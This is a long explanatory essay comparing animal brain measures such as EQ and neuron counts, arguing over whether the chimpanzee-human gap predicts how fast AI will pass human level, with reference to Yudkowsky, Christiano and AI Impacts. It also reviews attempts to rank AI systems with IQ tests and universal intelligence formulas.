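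Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used this method on 28 bird species in 2016. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw and a squirrel monkey each had roughly 3 billion neurons, and a rook and an owl monkey each had roughly 1.5 billion. The macaw had about 1.9 billion of its neurons in the pallium, slightly more than a rhesus macaque, whose brain is about four times as heavy.

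The table gives round figures for six animals. The quotients come from Jerison's formula and the masses shown.

| Animal | Body mass | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 7.0 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 385 g | 2.5 | 28 billion | 7 billion |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
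| Long-finned pilot whale (a large dolphin) | 940 kg | 2,900 g | 2.5 | No reliable count | 37 billion |
| Raven | 1.2 kg | 14 g | 1.0 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chicken (wild red junglefowl) | 1 kg | 3 g | 0.25 | 0.22 billion | 0.06 billion |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. Researchers estimated the chimpanzee's total from the brains of other primates, and the elephant's counts come from a single animal. Jerison devised his formula for mammals, so the birds' quotients are only illustrative.

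The whale's count is the most disputed. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted neurons in thin slices of its cortex and estimated that it has nearly twice as many cortical neurons as a person. Herculano-Houzel doubts such high counts and expects whales to have far fewer cortical neurons than people.

The order changes with the measure. The elephant is first in brain mass and total neurons, the human is first in EQ, and the pilot whale is first in pallial neurons if Mortensen's count is right. Logan and colleagues complain that researchers have favoured measures that put humans first, and EQ is a good example. If people prefer EQ for that reason, it isn't independent evidence that humans belong there.

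The other four animals rank in the same order on all four measures, with humans first, then chimpanzees, ravens and chickens. Any of these measures would therefore put a chicken below a chimpanzee and a chimpanzee below a human. But they are measures of brains, so they support a ranking by intelligence only if they predict what animals can do.

### Do more pallial neurons make an animal more flexible?

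Counting only the neurons in the pallium is appealing because that region does much of the planning in both mammals and birds. About 98% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, so leaving them out puts the elephant below humans and chimpanzees.

Leaving the cerebellum out of the neuron count may be right, but it needs a better justification than the ranking it produces. AI Impacts points out that the human cerebellum seems to contribute to thinking as well as movement. Logan and colleagues cite studies that link a relatively large cerebellum to tool use in primates and to complex nests in birds. An elephant's trunk contains tens of thousands of bundles of muscle fibres, and nobody knows how many of the elephant's roughly 250 billion cerebellar neurons are needed to control it.

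Some of the best evidence for using pallial neuron counts comes from a 2022 study in which Daniel Sol and colleagues compared neuron counts with reports of innovation in 111 bird species. Birds with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to try new foods and new ways of getting them. This helps explain why a crow can be so inventive with a small brain. However, the study relies on the same kind of reports that Logan had trouble with, and people may watch crows and parrots more eagerly than they watch quails.

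Herculano-Houzel argued in 2017 that cortical neuron counts predict MacLean and colleagues' self-control scores better than brain size does. That helps explain why ravens did so well with 14-gram brains. But jackdaws, with about half a billion pallial neurons, outscored rhesus macaques, which have more than three times as many. If the jackdaws' experience with transparent objects explains this, the test isn't strong evidence for neuron counts either.

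Logan and colleagues object more broadly to looking for one number in the brain that explains intelligence. A neuron count leaves out how the neurons connect, which chemicals they respond to and what the animal uses them for. Some spiders plan a route to their prey, and bees can tell small numbers apart, with far fewer neurons than any bird. Selection can improve one behaviour by changing one small part of the brain, which hardly alters the total neuron count.

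They also describe one of the few experiments that changed brain size on purpose. Researchers bred guppies for large or small brains, producing two lines that differed by about 15% in brain size relative to body size. The large-brained fish did better on some learning tasks, but nearly all the effects appeared only in one sex or under particular test conditions. A larger brain can evidently help, but not as uniformly as a single scale would suggest.

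Logan and colleagues would rather study closely related species that behave differently, and look for the parts of the brain responsible. That is a sensible way to find out how brains produce behaviour, but it won't show how a chicken compares with a chimpanzee. They would probably say that question is too vague to be worth asking. They may go too far. One of their main complaints is that a gram of brain isn't equivalent across species, and counting neurons addresses this. A crude measure can also still be useful when the differences are very large. A chimpanzee has more than a hundred times as many pallial neurons as a chicken, and it would be surprising if that made no difference to what it can learn.

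### What a rough order can support

The order is most useful for comparing animals that are far apart on it. A researcher who wanted to study planning in a bird and knew only the neuron counts would do well to pick a raven over a chicken. Someone who knew only Deaner's ranking could reasonably expect an ape to do better than a lemur on a new problem, as long as both could see and reach it. The order is much less reliable for neighbours, such as ravens and macaws or gorillas and orangutans, because one unfamiliar object in a test could reverse the result.

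Neuron counts and brain masses have a true zero, but they don't show how much more intelligent one species is than another, because nobody has shown how to convert them into amounts of intelligence. In the table, a human has 450 times a chicken's brain mass, about 390 times its neurons, about 270 times its pallial neurons and 28 times its EQ. On the same measures, a human's figures are 2.3 to 3.5 times a chimpanzee's. Those multiples are fairly modest, given that chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks and humans build telescopes. Either a small increase in neurons can have very large effects, or much of the difference comes from something not counted, such as language or the skills that each generation learns from the last.

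## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans predict how fast AI will pass human level?

People who forecast AI use the gap between chimpanzees and humans in two arguments. The narrow-range argument is that humans are so far above chimpanzees that the human range (from the least to the most able people) must be narrow by comparison, so AI will cross it quickly. The brain-change argument is that evolution turned an ape into a human with fairly modest changes to the brain, so modest improvements to an AI may also make it vastly more powerful.

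The difference between an ape's brain and ours is large according to the narrow-range argument but modest according to the brain-change argument. Someone can consistently believe both, because the difference could be large compared with the differences between two people and still small compared with its effects. But anyone who makes both arguments has to say what they are measuring the difference against.

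### From a short distance to a short time

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) explains the narrow-range argument with dates. A forecaster who expects even steps might predict that AI will match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the human range is narrow, AI could instead match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had found this argument convincing and thought the history of computer Go supported it, but evidence from AI Impacts made him reconsider.

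The argument starts from the claim on Read the Sequences that the village idiot and Einstein are close together "in the space of brain designs", and ends with a claim about how fast AI will pass human level. The meaning of "distance" has to change along the way. At first it means how much two brains differ, then how much better one of them performs, and finally how much work engineers must do to take a machine from one level to the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates performance from engineering effort, and argues that we can infer little about either from the similarity of human brains.

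Runners, for example, have bodies of nearly the same design, but the fastest are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. AI Impacts also points out that a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a living one. Building the equivalent of a dead brain would not show that an engineer was close to building a live one.

Genetics helps explain how people with similar brains can differ so much in ability. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so each of us carries a somewhat different set. Some people will therefore think less well than others, whether it is easy or hard to improve on the human design. Similarly, being able to make a machine worse by breaking a random part doesn't mean you can make it better by adding one. This is a strong objection to the narrow-range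 argument, but it also means that large differences between people don't prove AI progress will be slow.

AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide when measured by performance. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored 0 and somebody scored 100. The Putnam scores are weak evidence because of the floor effect. The problems are so hard that a student who solves none of them may still be good at mathematics. Shockley's figures are better evidence, although a researcher's output also depends on experience, colleagues and luck.

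### How long machines took to cross the human range

The history of AI is a more direct test. Chess players' Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. AI Impacts found that programs took roughly 40 years to climb from 1300 to 2800, an average of 37.5 points a year. Under the Elo formula, a 37.5-point lead gives an expected score of about 55%, so each year's best program was, on average, only slightly better than the previous year's.

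AI Impacts first estimated that Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that they took more than 30 years to cross the full range, from some time before 1987 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. AI Impacts later estimated around 50 years for chess, from beginner to superhuman play, and AI Impacts (2020) estimated more than 30 years for English draughts.

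Alexander had once used Go to argue the opposite. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. So AI took about six months to cross the professional range, but more than 30 years to cross the whole human range. The longer figure matters here because the narrow-range argument is about everyone from the village idiot to Einstein.

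The argument also implies that if the human range is narrow, AI should spend a long time below it and then cross it quickly. Korzekwa (2020) has estimated both periods for the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates them for a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level |
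|---|---|---|
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years |
| Recognising pictures | Over 14 years | 3 years |

Picture recognition fits the prediction well, while Go and StarCraft contradict it.

But the picture test may make the human range look narrower than it is. For the bottom of the range, AI Impacts used five untrained people, who got 74% to 89% right. For the top, it used the 94.9% scored by the better of two people who had practised for a research project. Hardly anyone takes such tests for fun, so we don't know how well a champion would do. Millions of people play chess, and some train for decades, which raises the top of the range.

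This also weakens the evidence from games. A chess beginner and a world champion differ mostly in practice, so the 2,000 Elo points between them don't measure the difference between an ordinary person and a genius. Einstein would have been near the bottom of the range on the day he learned the rules. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence may behave differently from board games, partly because training may affect it less.

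How long AI takes to pass human level also depends on the method it uses. One of Alexander's readers commented that early chess programs searched through possible sequences of moves. Each extra move ahead multiplies the number of positions to check, so even with exponentially faster computers, the programs could look only a few more moves ahead each decade. Their play would therefore improve steadily over a long period. A program that could tell which moves were worth considering might have improved faster on the same computers.

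### Why similar brains might perform so differently

Alexander accepted that machines had taken decades to cross the human range in game after game, and asked how this could be true if human brains are so alike. He thought mutations explained why people differ, but not why those differences should look large compared with the difference between a person and a mouse.

He then considered whether people play chess with only a small part of their brain's power. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of the game's blocks, and it does only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. If human brains evolved for things like swinging through trees, most of us may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and a grandmaster may have found a more direct one. Small differences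 in how well people use their brains could then produce large differences in how well they play.

This is plausible for chess and mental arithmetic, but Alexander saw that driving didn't fit. Recognising objects and steering around them are much closer to what brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another of Alexander's explanations fits driving better. A self-driving car may already have faster reflexes than any human and never get lost, but cope badly with ice or an animal in the road. Its overall performance is then within the human range even though few of its individual skills are. It can stay in that range for years, because it has to fix its worst weakness before it can beat good drivers, and improving its strengths won't help much. He thought this explanation was true but found it suspicious that the strengths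 and weaknesses so often averaged out to about human level.

Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is enormous. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans score so far above other animals that someone can be far below Einstein and still far above a chimpanzee. He compares this to whales, because two kinds of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

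Even if these scores were real, we couldn't use them to predict how fast AI will progress without also knowing how its score grows. Suppose AI starts at zero and gains 4 points a year. It matches the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50, so it takes 37.5 years to cross the human range. If its score instead doubles every 5 years, it takes 6.6 years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot and 10 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

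Alexander looked for real measurements to support his invented scale. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he noted that this range was about as large as the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. But brain size is a poor guide to differences in intelligence between people. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives its correlation with IQ as about 0.3, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Alexander knew the comparison was rough, and in the end he was unsure whether any of his explanations was right.

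### Mathematics and driving since 2017

AI has recently progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their system solved 55% of a sample of school word problems, on which a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best AI score at that time was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

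The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, down from 50, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the answer key can lower a good system's score, so some of the increase may come from the corrections. But the corrections can't explain most of the increase unless errors were far more common in Tier 4 than in the rest of FrontierMath.

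Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so the 14 months from 5% to 97.6% cover only the top of the human range. Starting from the children's level in 2021, AI took about five years to cross the range. That is far slower than Alexander's one day, but much faster than the decades it took in chess and Go. This is decent evidence that AI can quickly cross a wide range of human ability in a subject that people associate with genius. But someone else chose these problems and a computer can check the answers, whereas a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

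Driving has taken longer. In 2004 no vehicle finished a desert race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the best one covered only about 7 miles. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. These figures are the company's own and come from four American cities where it seldom snows. If they are right, and Alexander was right that the cars were already within the human range in 2017, the cars took up to eight more years to become better than the average human driver.

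Extrapolating from such rates can be badly misleading. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate, the rest would take about 2,000 years. That forecast assumes that researchers will keep using similar methods with similar effort, and in AI they often haven't. AI Impacts also warns that its own figures may be a poor guide if future progress comes from AI systems improving themselves.

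The time AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans varied by task: about 50 years in chess, perhaps five in mathematics problems and three in picture recognition. Each figure depends on who counts as a beginner and who counts as the best. Nobody can check whether the gap between beginners and the best humans is small compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because no chimpanzee has a score in chess or algebra. The record does show that AI can go from a child's level to an expert's within a few years on some tasks, so a system that looks weak today may improve quickly.

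### What a larger brain bought

Yudkowsky uses the brain-change argument to estimate what happens when an AI improves its own design. He mainly asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and calls this amount *k*. If *k* is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and an AI that could make them quickly would soon be far more intelligent than humans.

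Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against people who expect *k* to be low because they think intelligence has sharply diminishing returns, with each further gain taking many times as much effort as the last. Our brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better organisation, not size. Whatever the contribution of each, evolution didn't need a brain a hundred times larger, and it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to us as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

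He finds another clue in the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

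This is a good argument against the view that intelligence always runs into steep diminishing returns. But it gives only a rough limit, and Yudkowsky admits that we learn "very little quantitatively" from the evidence about the returns on larger brains. The argument is also about how much having better brains helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, not how much better they could think.

We also can't work out *k* from the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because no ape ever redesigned its own brain. Natural selection improved their brains, at much the same pace however clever the apes became. Yudkowsky's conclusion also assumes that an AI could improve itself, and do it well. Evolution suggests that there were large gains to be found, but whether an AI can find more, and how quickly, depends on facts about AI.

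### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes the comparison between evolution and AI development in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects what he calls a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would still be extraordinarily fast by today's standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double.

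He replies that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. A chimpanzee needs to find fruit, climb and get along with other chimpanzees, and designing a better tool for its grandchildren does little for its own survival. So chimpanzees don't show us how good a brain of their size could be at science or engineering. Once selection began to favour such abilities in our ancestors, progress may have been fairly steady, and it looks like a leap only because we compare ourselves with an animal that wasn't selected for them.

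AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is possible, somebody will probably build and sell it first. Recent years fit this fairly well, since companies sold millions of people language models that still made mistakes few adults would make. This is evidence against AI staying useless for a long time and then suddenly leaping ahead, though it doesn't rule out a leap from today's systems.

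The strongest objection to Christiano is that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either. Yudkowsky finds it amazing that people can program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Changes that helped our ancestors hunt and outwit each other also turned out to be useful for nuclear physics. Similarly, AI developers could improve a system for one purpose and find that it has become much better at many others. So Christiano has given a good reason why AI may improve less suddenly than the gap suggests, but he hasn't ruled out large unintended gains.

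In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, points to a different weakness. He expects Christiano to agree that chimpanzees have good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words easily, have no simple language of their own. If a few simple changes would have made apes much better at culture, evolution did not produce them for a long time. Ngo asks whether AI developers will always find and use simple changes that would make their systems much more powerful.

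AI researchers missed at least one simple way to improve language models for a while. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a large language model a few examples of problems solved step by step, so that it would write out its own steps before answering. Its score on the school word problems that Cobbe's team had collected rose from about 18% to 57%, with no change to the model itself. Such a big gain from a small change fits Ngo's argument. But researchers found the method within a few years of building such models, and it didn't by itself transform the world, which is closer to what Christiano expects.

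### Lost explorers and cumulative culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate the planet largely because of cumulative culture, in which skills build up over generations, rather than because of individual brains. On this view, humans would be rather feeble without other people's knowledge.

His evidence includes European explorers who got into trouble in places where other people lived comfortably. In the 1840s Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all the men died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for generations. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had human brains and were strongly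 motivated to survive, but they couldn't work out in a few months what others had learned over centuries.

Henrich also points to the children in Herrmann's experiments, who did much better than apes at learning from others but only about as well on physical problems. His most disputed case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argues that its population then lost complex tools because too few people were left to learn and pass on difficult skills. Other researchers reply that Tasmanians may have stopped needing some of those tools.

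The timing of human achievements also supports him. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only around 12,000 years ago, and people first landed on the Moon in 1969. Human brains changed little between farming and the Moon landing, while human power grew enormously. Most of the gap people picture when they compare a rocket with a termite stick therefore appeared long after the changes in the brain.

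Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't. Yudkowsky notes that the more of this difference we attribute to writing or to the number of people, the less we can attribute to better brains. He says a larger or better-organised AI might then have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over chimpanzees, which would weaken his own argument.

### Chimpanzees and bumblebees learn from experts

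Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether other animals can learn from each other something they fail to work out alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee from each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned to use the box.

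Alice Bridges and colleagues did something similar with bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Bees without a teacher failed even with up to 24 days to try. The researchers managed to train some bees, but only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that then spent time with a trained one, 5 learned both steps without ever getting the extra reward.

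These results count against the idea that only humans can learn from others what they can't invent for themselves. A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons, so this kind of learning doesn't need a large brain. But the animals had only 24 days or three months to invent the behavior, and a wild population, with far more animals and far more time, might manage it. In both experiments, people supplied the original invention and no animal improved it. The experiments show that chimpanzees and bees can learn one step beyond what they find alone, while human culture has taken thousands of steps, each building on the last.

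In an older experiment, published in 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and offering a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. Children who copied more and received more instruction and help tended to get further. The children may also have had more experience with similar toys, but the chimpanzees had twelve times as long.

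Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that other animals have some cumulative culture, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning it can keep growing in new directions without an obvious limit. Their view fits the new experiments better than the older view that animals have none. Henrich's case still largely holds, because it depends on human culture having built up far more than any other species' culture, which it clearly has.

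### What culture requires from a brain

One reply to Henrich is that chimpanzees would need different brains to make much use of human culture. Yudkowsky thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Apes raised by people provide some evidence for this view. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned much more than wild bonobos do, but a child who grows up among the same people and objects learns far more than Kanzi did.

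Culture and brains probably also shaped each other. As our ancestors accumulated useful skills, individuals who learned more easily from others had an advantage, and better learners could then accumulate still more skills. Henrich argues for this feedback himself. If he is right, we can't divide the gap into a share for brains and a share for culture, because each would have achieved little without the other. The cases of the explorers and Kanzi show that neither a human brain nor access to human culture is enough on its own.

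A language model learns much of human culture before anybody uses it, because it is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes don't record what an animal learns during its life, so almost everything an ape learned died with it. When our ancestors became able to pass on what they knew, they could suddenly keep knowledge that would previously have been lost. AI developers have less to gain in this way, since they already train their systems on what earlier people, and sometimes earlier systems, have produced.

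This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the leap that culture gave humans, but it doesn't rule out a different one. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it along the way, and an expert can't copy her skills into a student. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein that share their thoughts perfectly. He suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the point where sharing knowledge becomes useful.

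He also gives the best answer to this, which is that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit, and a group that shares everything might do only somewhat better than one that shares the most important discoveries. He then asks why, if so, such large gains followed the printing press when people could already speak and write. Printing is a fair example, but many other things changed in Europe over the same centuries, so it's hard to know how much printing contributed to the gains.

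Comparing chimpanzees with humans can't show how much faster AI systems would improve by copying skills from one another, because neither species can copy skills between minds. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same problems to two groups of equally capable AI agents, one whose members share everything they learn and one whose members don't, and comparing how fast each group improves.

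## Can AI systems be placed on one intelligence scale with humans and animals?

Unlike chimpanzees and chickens, AI systems can read IQ questions and answer them in words, and the best now score well above the average person. If a score meant the same for a machine as for a person, it would rank the machine against humans, though not against animals.

### Machines take IQ tests

A simple program can do fairly well on IQ tests. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, tried a program of about 960 lines on 12 tests, and it scored 96 on average. The program was an undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester.

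The program could answer two main kinds of question. For a number series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it tried common patterns until one fitted (here, doubling and subtracting one, which gives 65). For puzzles about completing words, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most questions into a form it could read. When they couldn't, as with pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing.

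Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 106 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck but only about 68 on three others, and it did poorly on language and general knowledge. A person's scores on different IQ tests usually vary much less.

Language models score higher, without anyone having programmed them with rules for particular puzzles. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project regularly gives them IQ tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on a test published online by Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, but only 116 on a test that Lott keeps offline. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the web pages used to train o3 may also have included the public questions or discussions of their answers. On tests chosen to avoid this problem, scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026.

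Even a score on unseen questions is less informative about a machine than about a person. Someone with an IQ of 125 will probably do well at university but is very unlikely to solve research-level mathematics problems. Language models were scoring about 125 only months before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a prediction of their mathematical ability based on IQ would have been far too low.

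IQ predicts other abilities in people because they have similar brains and grow up learning many of the same things, so somebody who is good at number series is usually good at many other tasks. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that IQ testers assume they aren't testing a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, or even an ape, but Sanghi and Dowe's program was little more than such a collection. A language model can do far more, but it learned so differently from people that we can't assume that if it is good at one task it will be good at others, as people usually are.

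### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, thought a quiz was a poor test of a machine. In *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011), he offered to write a new set of tests that would give a computer an IQ. At the easier level, programmers could adapt the computer to the kinds of question on the test. At the harder level, they had to supply all its algorithms beforehand. He thought only a computer that passed the harder level could count as truly intelligent.

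Detterman had a good case, because winning a quiz requires only the skills that the quiz uses, whereas an IQ test covers several kinds of reasoning. New questions would also have exposed a program that relied on a list of familiar patterns.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agreed that IQ tests were better than chess or *Jeopardy!*, but expected the challenge to become a contest between testers and programmers. Psychologists could choose questions that ordinary people pass and current machines fail. Programmers would improve their machines, and the psychologists would have to look for new questions. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, have gone through the same cycle. Such questions can separate people from the latest machines, but they don't measure how intelligent either is.

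They also objected that machines have no norm group. A programmer can build a machine that gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong, so nobody can work out how difficult a question is for machines in general. Psychologists also can't assume that a question is as difficult for machines as it is for people. Number series are closely related to g in people, yet a short program can solve many of them. People can read distorted letters with almost no thought, but for years computers could not read them.

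This objection is weaker for language models. Companies build them in similar ways and train them on similar text, and a model that does well on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) tends to do well on others, so it makes sense to talk about an average language model. But norms for language models could only be used to compare them with each other, just as norms for chimpanzees could only be used to compare chimpanzees.

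### A formula for any agent

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that needs no norm group. They consider any agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. For each environment, *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, and *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there. Then:

agent's score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

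Each extra bit in the program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Unlike IQ, the measure has a true zero, which is the score of an agent that never earns any reward.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and rewards run from 0 to 1. In one programming language, the maze takes 3 bits to program and the card game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In another language, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3, so the weights are swapped. Real programs would be much longer, but their weights would be calculated the same way.

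| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5/8 + 1/32 = 0.094 | 0.5/32 + 1/8 = 0.141 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8/8 = 0.100 | 0.8/32 = 0.025 |

Agent B scores slightly higher than agent A in the first language, although B plays cards very badly. When the same two agents are scored in the second language, A scores more than five times as much as B.

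Theorists call the computer or language that fixes these lengths the reference machine. For any two reference machines, the values of *K* differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent that a computer can run can score close to the maximum or close to the minimum, depending on the reference machine. Most of these machines would be bizarre, and a researcher could insist on a more natural one, but someone would have to decide what counts as natural, much as someone ranking dogs against chimpanzees has to decide how much each task counts.

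There is also no general way to calculate *K*. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could do it. With a few more instructions, that program could search for an environment with a *K* of more than a million bits and then reproduce it. The enlarged program would still be far shorter than a million bits, but no program that short can reproduce that environment, so the original program can't exist. Researchers can often find a short program for an environment, but they can't in general prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter suggest using a computable measure that also takes account of how long the program runs, and testing agents on a sample of environments.

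### When the algorithm keeps up with people

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could work for people, animals and machines, and they call the study of such tests universal psychometrics. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes giving everyone the same task through different interfaces. A person might see symbols on a screen, a program might receive numbers, and an animal might earn food. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were thinking partly of people with locked-in syndrome, who may be thought unconscious until someone notices that they can answer by blinking.

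An interface is fair only if it doesn't give away part of the answer or hide part of the problem. This is hard to guarantee when testing an animal. The cleaner fish's two-plate task seemed to hide the important clue from capuchins until experimenters coloured the food instead of the plates.

In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype of a universal intelligence test to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The people didn't clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest several reasons, including that the patterns were simple, the test didn't get harder for those who did well, and it didn't involve interacting with other agents. They conclude that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly.

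The test's designers were surely right to reject the result, since Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a journey. But they rejected it because they already believed that people are more intelligent than the algorithm. The test was supposed to avoid human bias, yet its designers wouldn't trust it unless it ranked humans first. It is hard to see how we could ever change our ranking because of such a test.

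Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, argued for measuring abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. In 2025 he, Lexin Zhou and colleagues did this for language models. They used 18 scales to rate how much of an ability or field of knowledge each question demands. For each scale, they estimated the level of demand at which a model succeeds about half the time, which gives each model a profile of 18 numbers.

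A profile is more useful than a total for predicting what a model can do. If a task demands a lot of logical reasoning and little specialist knowledge, a researcher can look at the model's levels on those two scales. A profile also avoids the problem with norms, because the ratings describe the questions and don't depend on who answers them correctly. But it doesn't rank two models with different strengths unless someone decides how to combine the scales. Many of the questions also require language, so a chimpanzee would need a different test.

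### Compression as intelligence

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published another test, SuperARC, in 2026. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, they define intelligence as repeatedly condensing information to find deeper patterns. If a million digits follow a rule, a short program can replace them, and anyone who has found that program can predict the next digit. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil also describes science as compression, because astronomers replaced long records of the planets' positions with a few laws.

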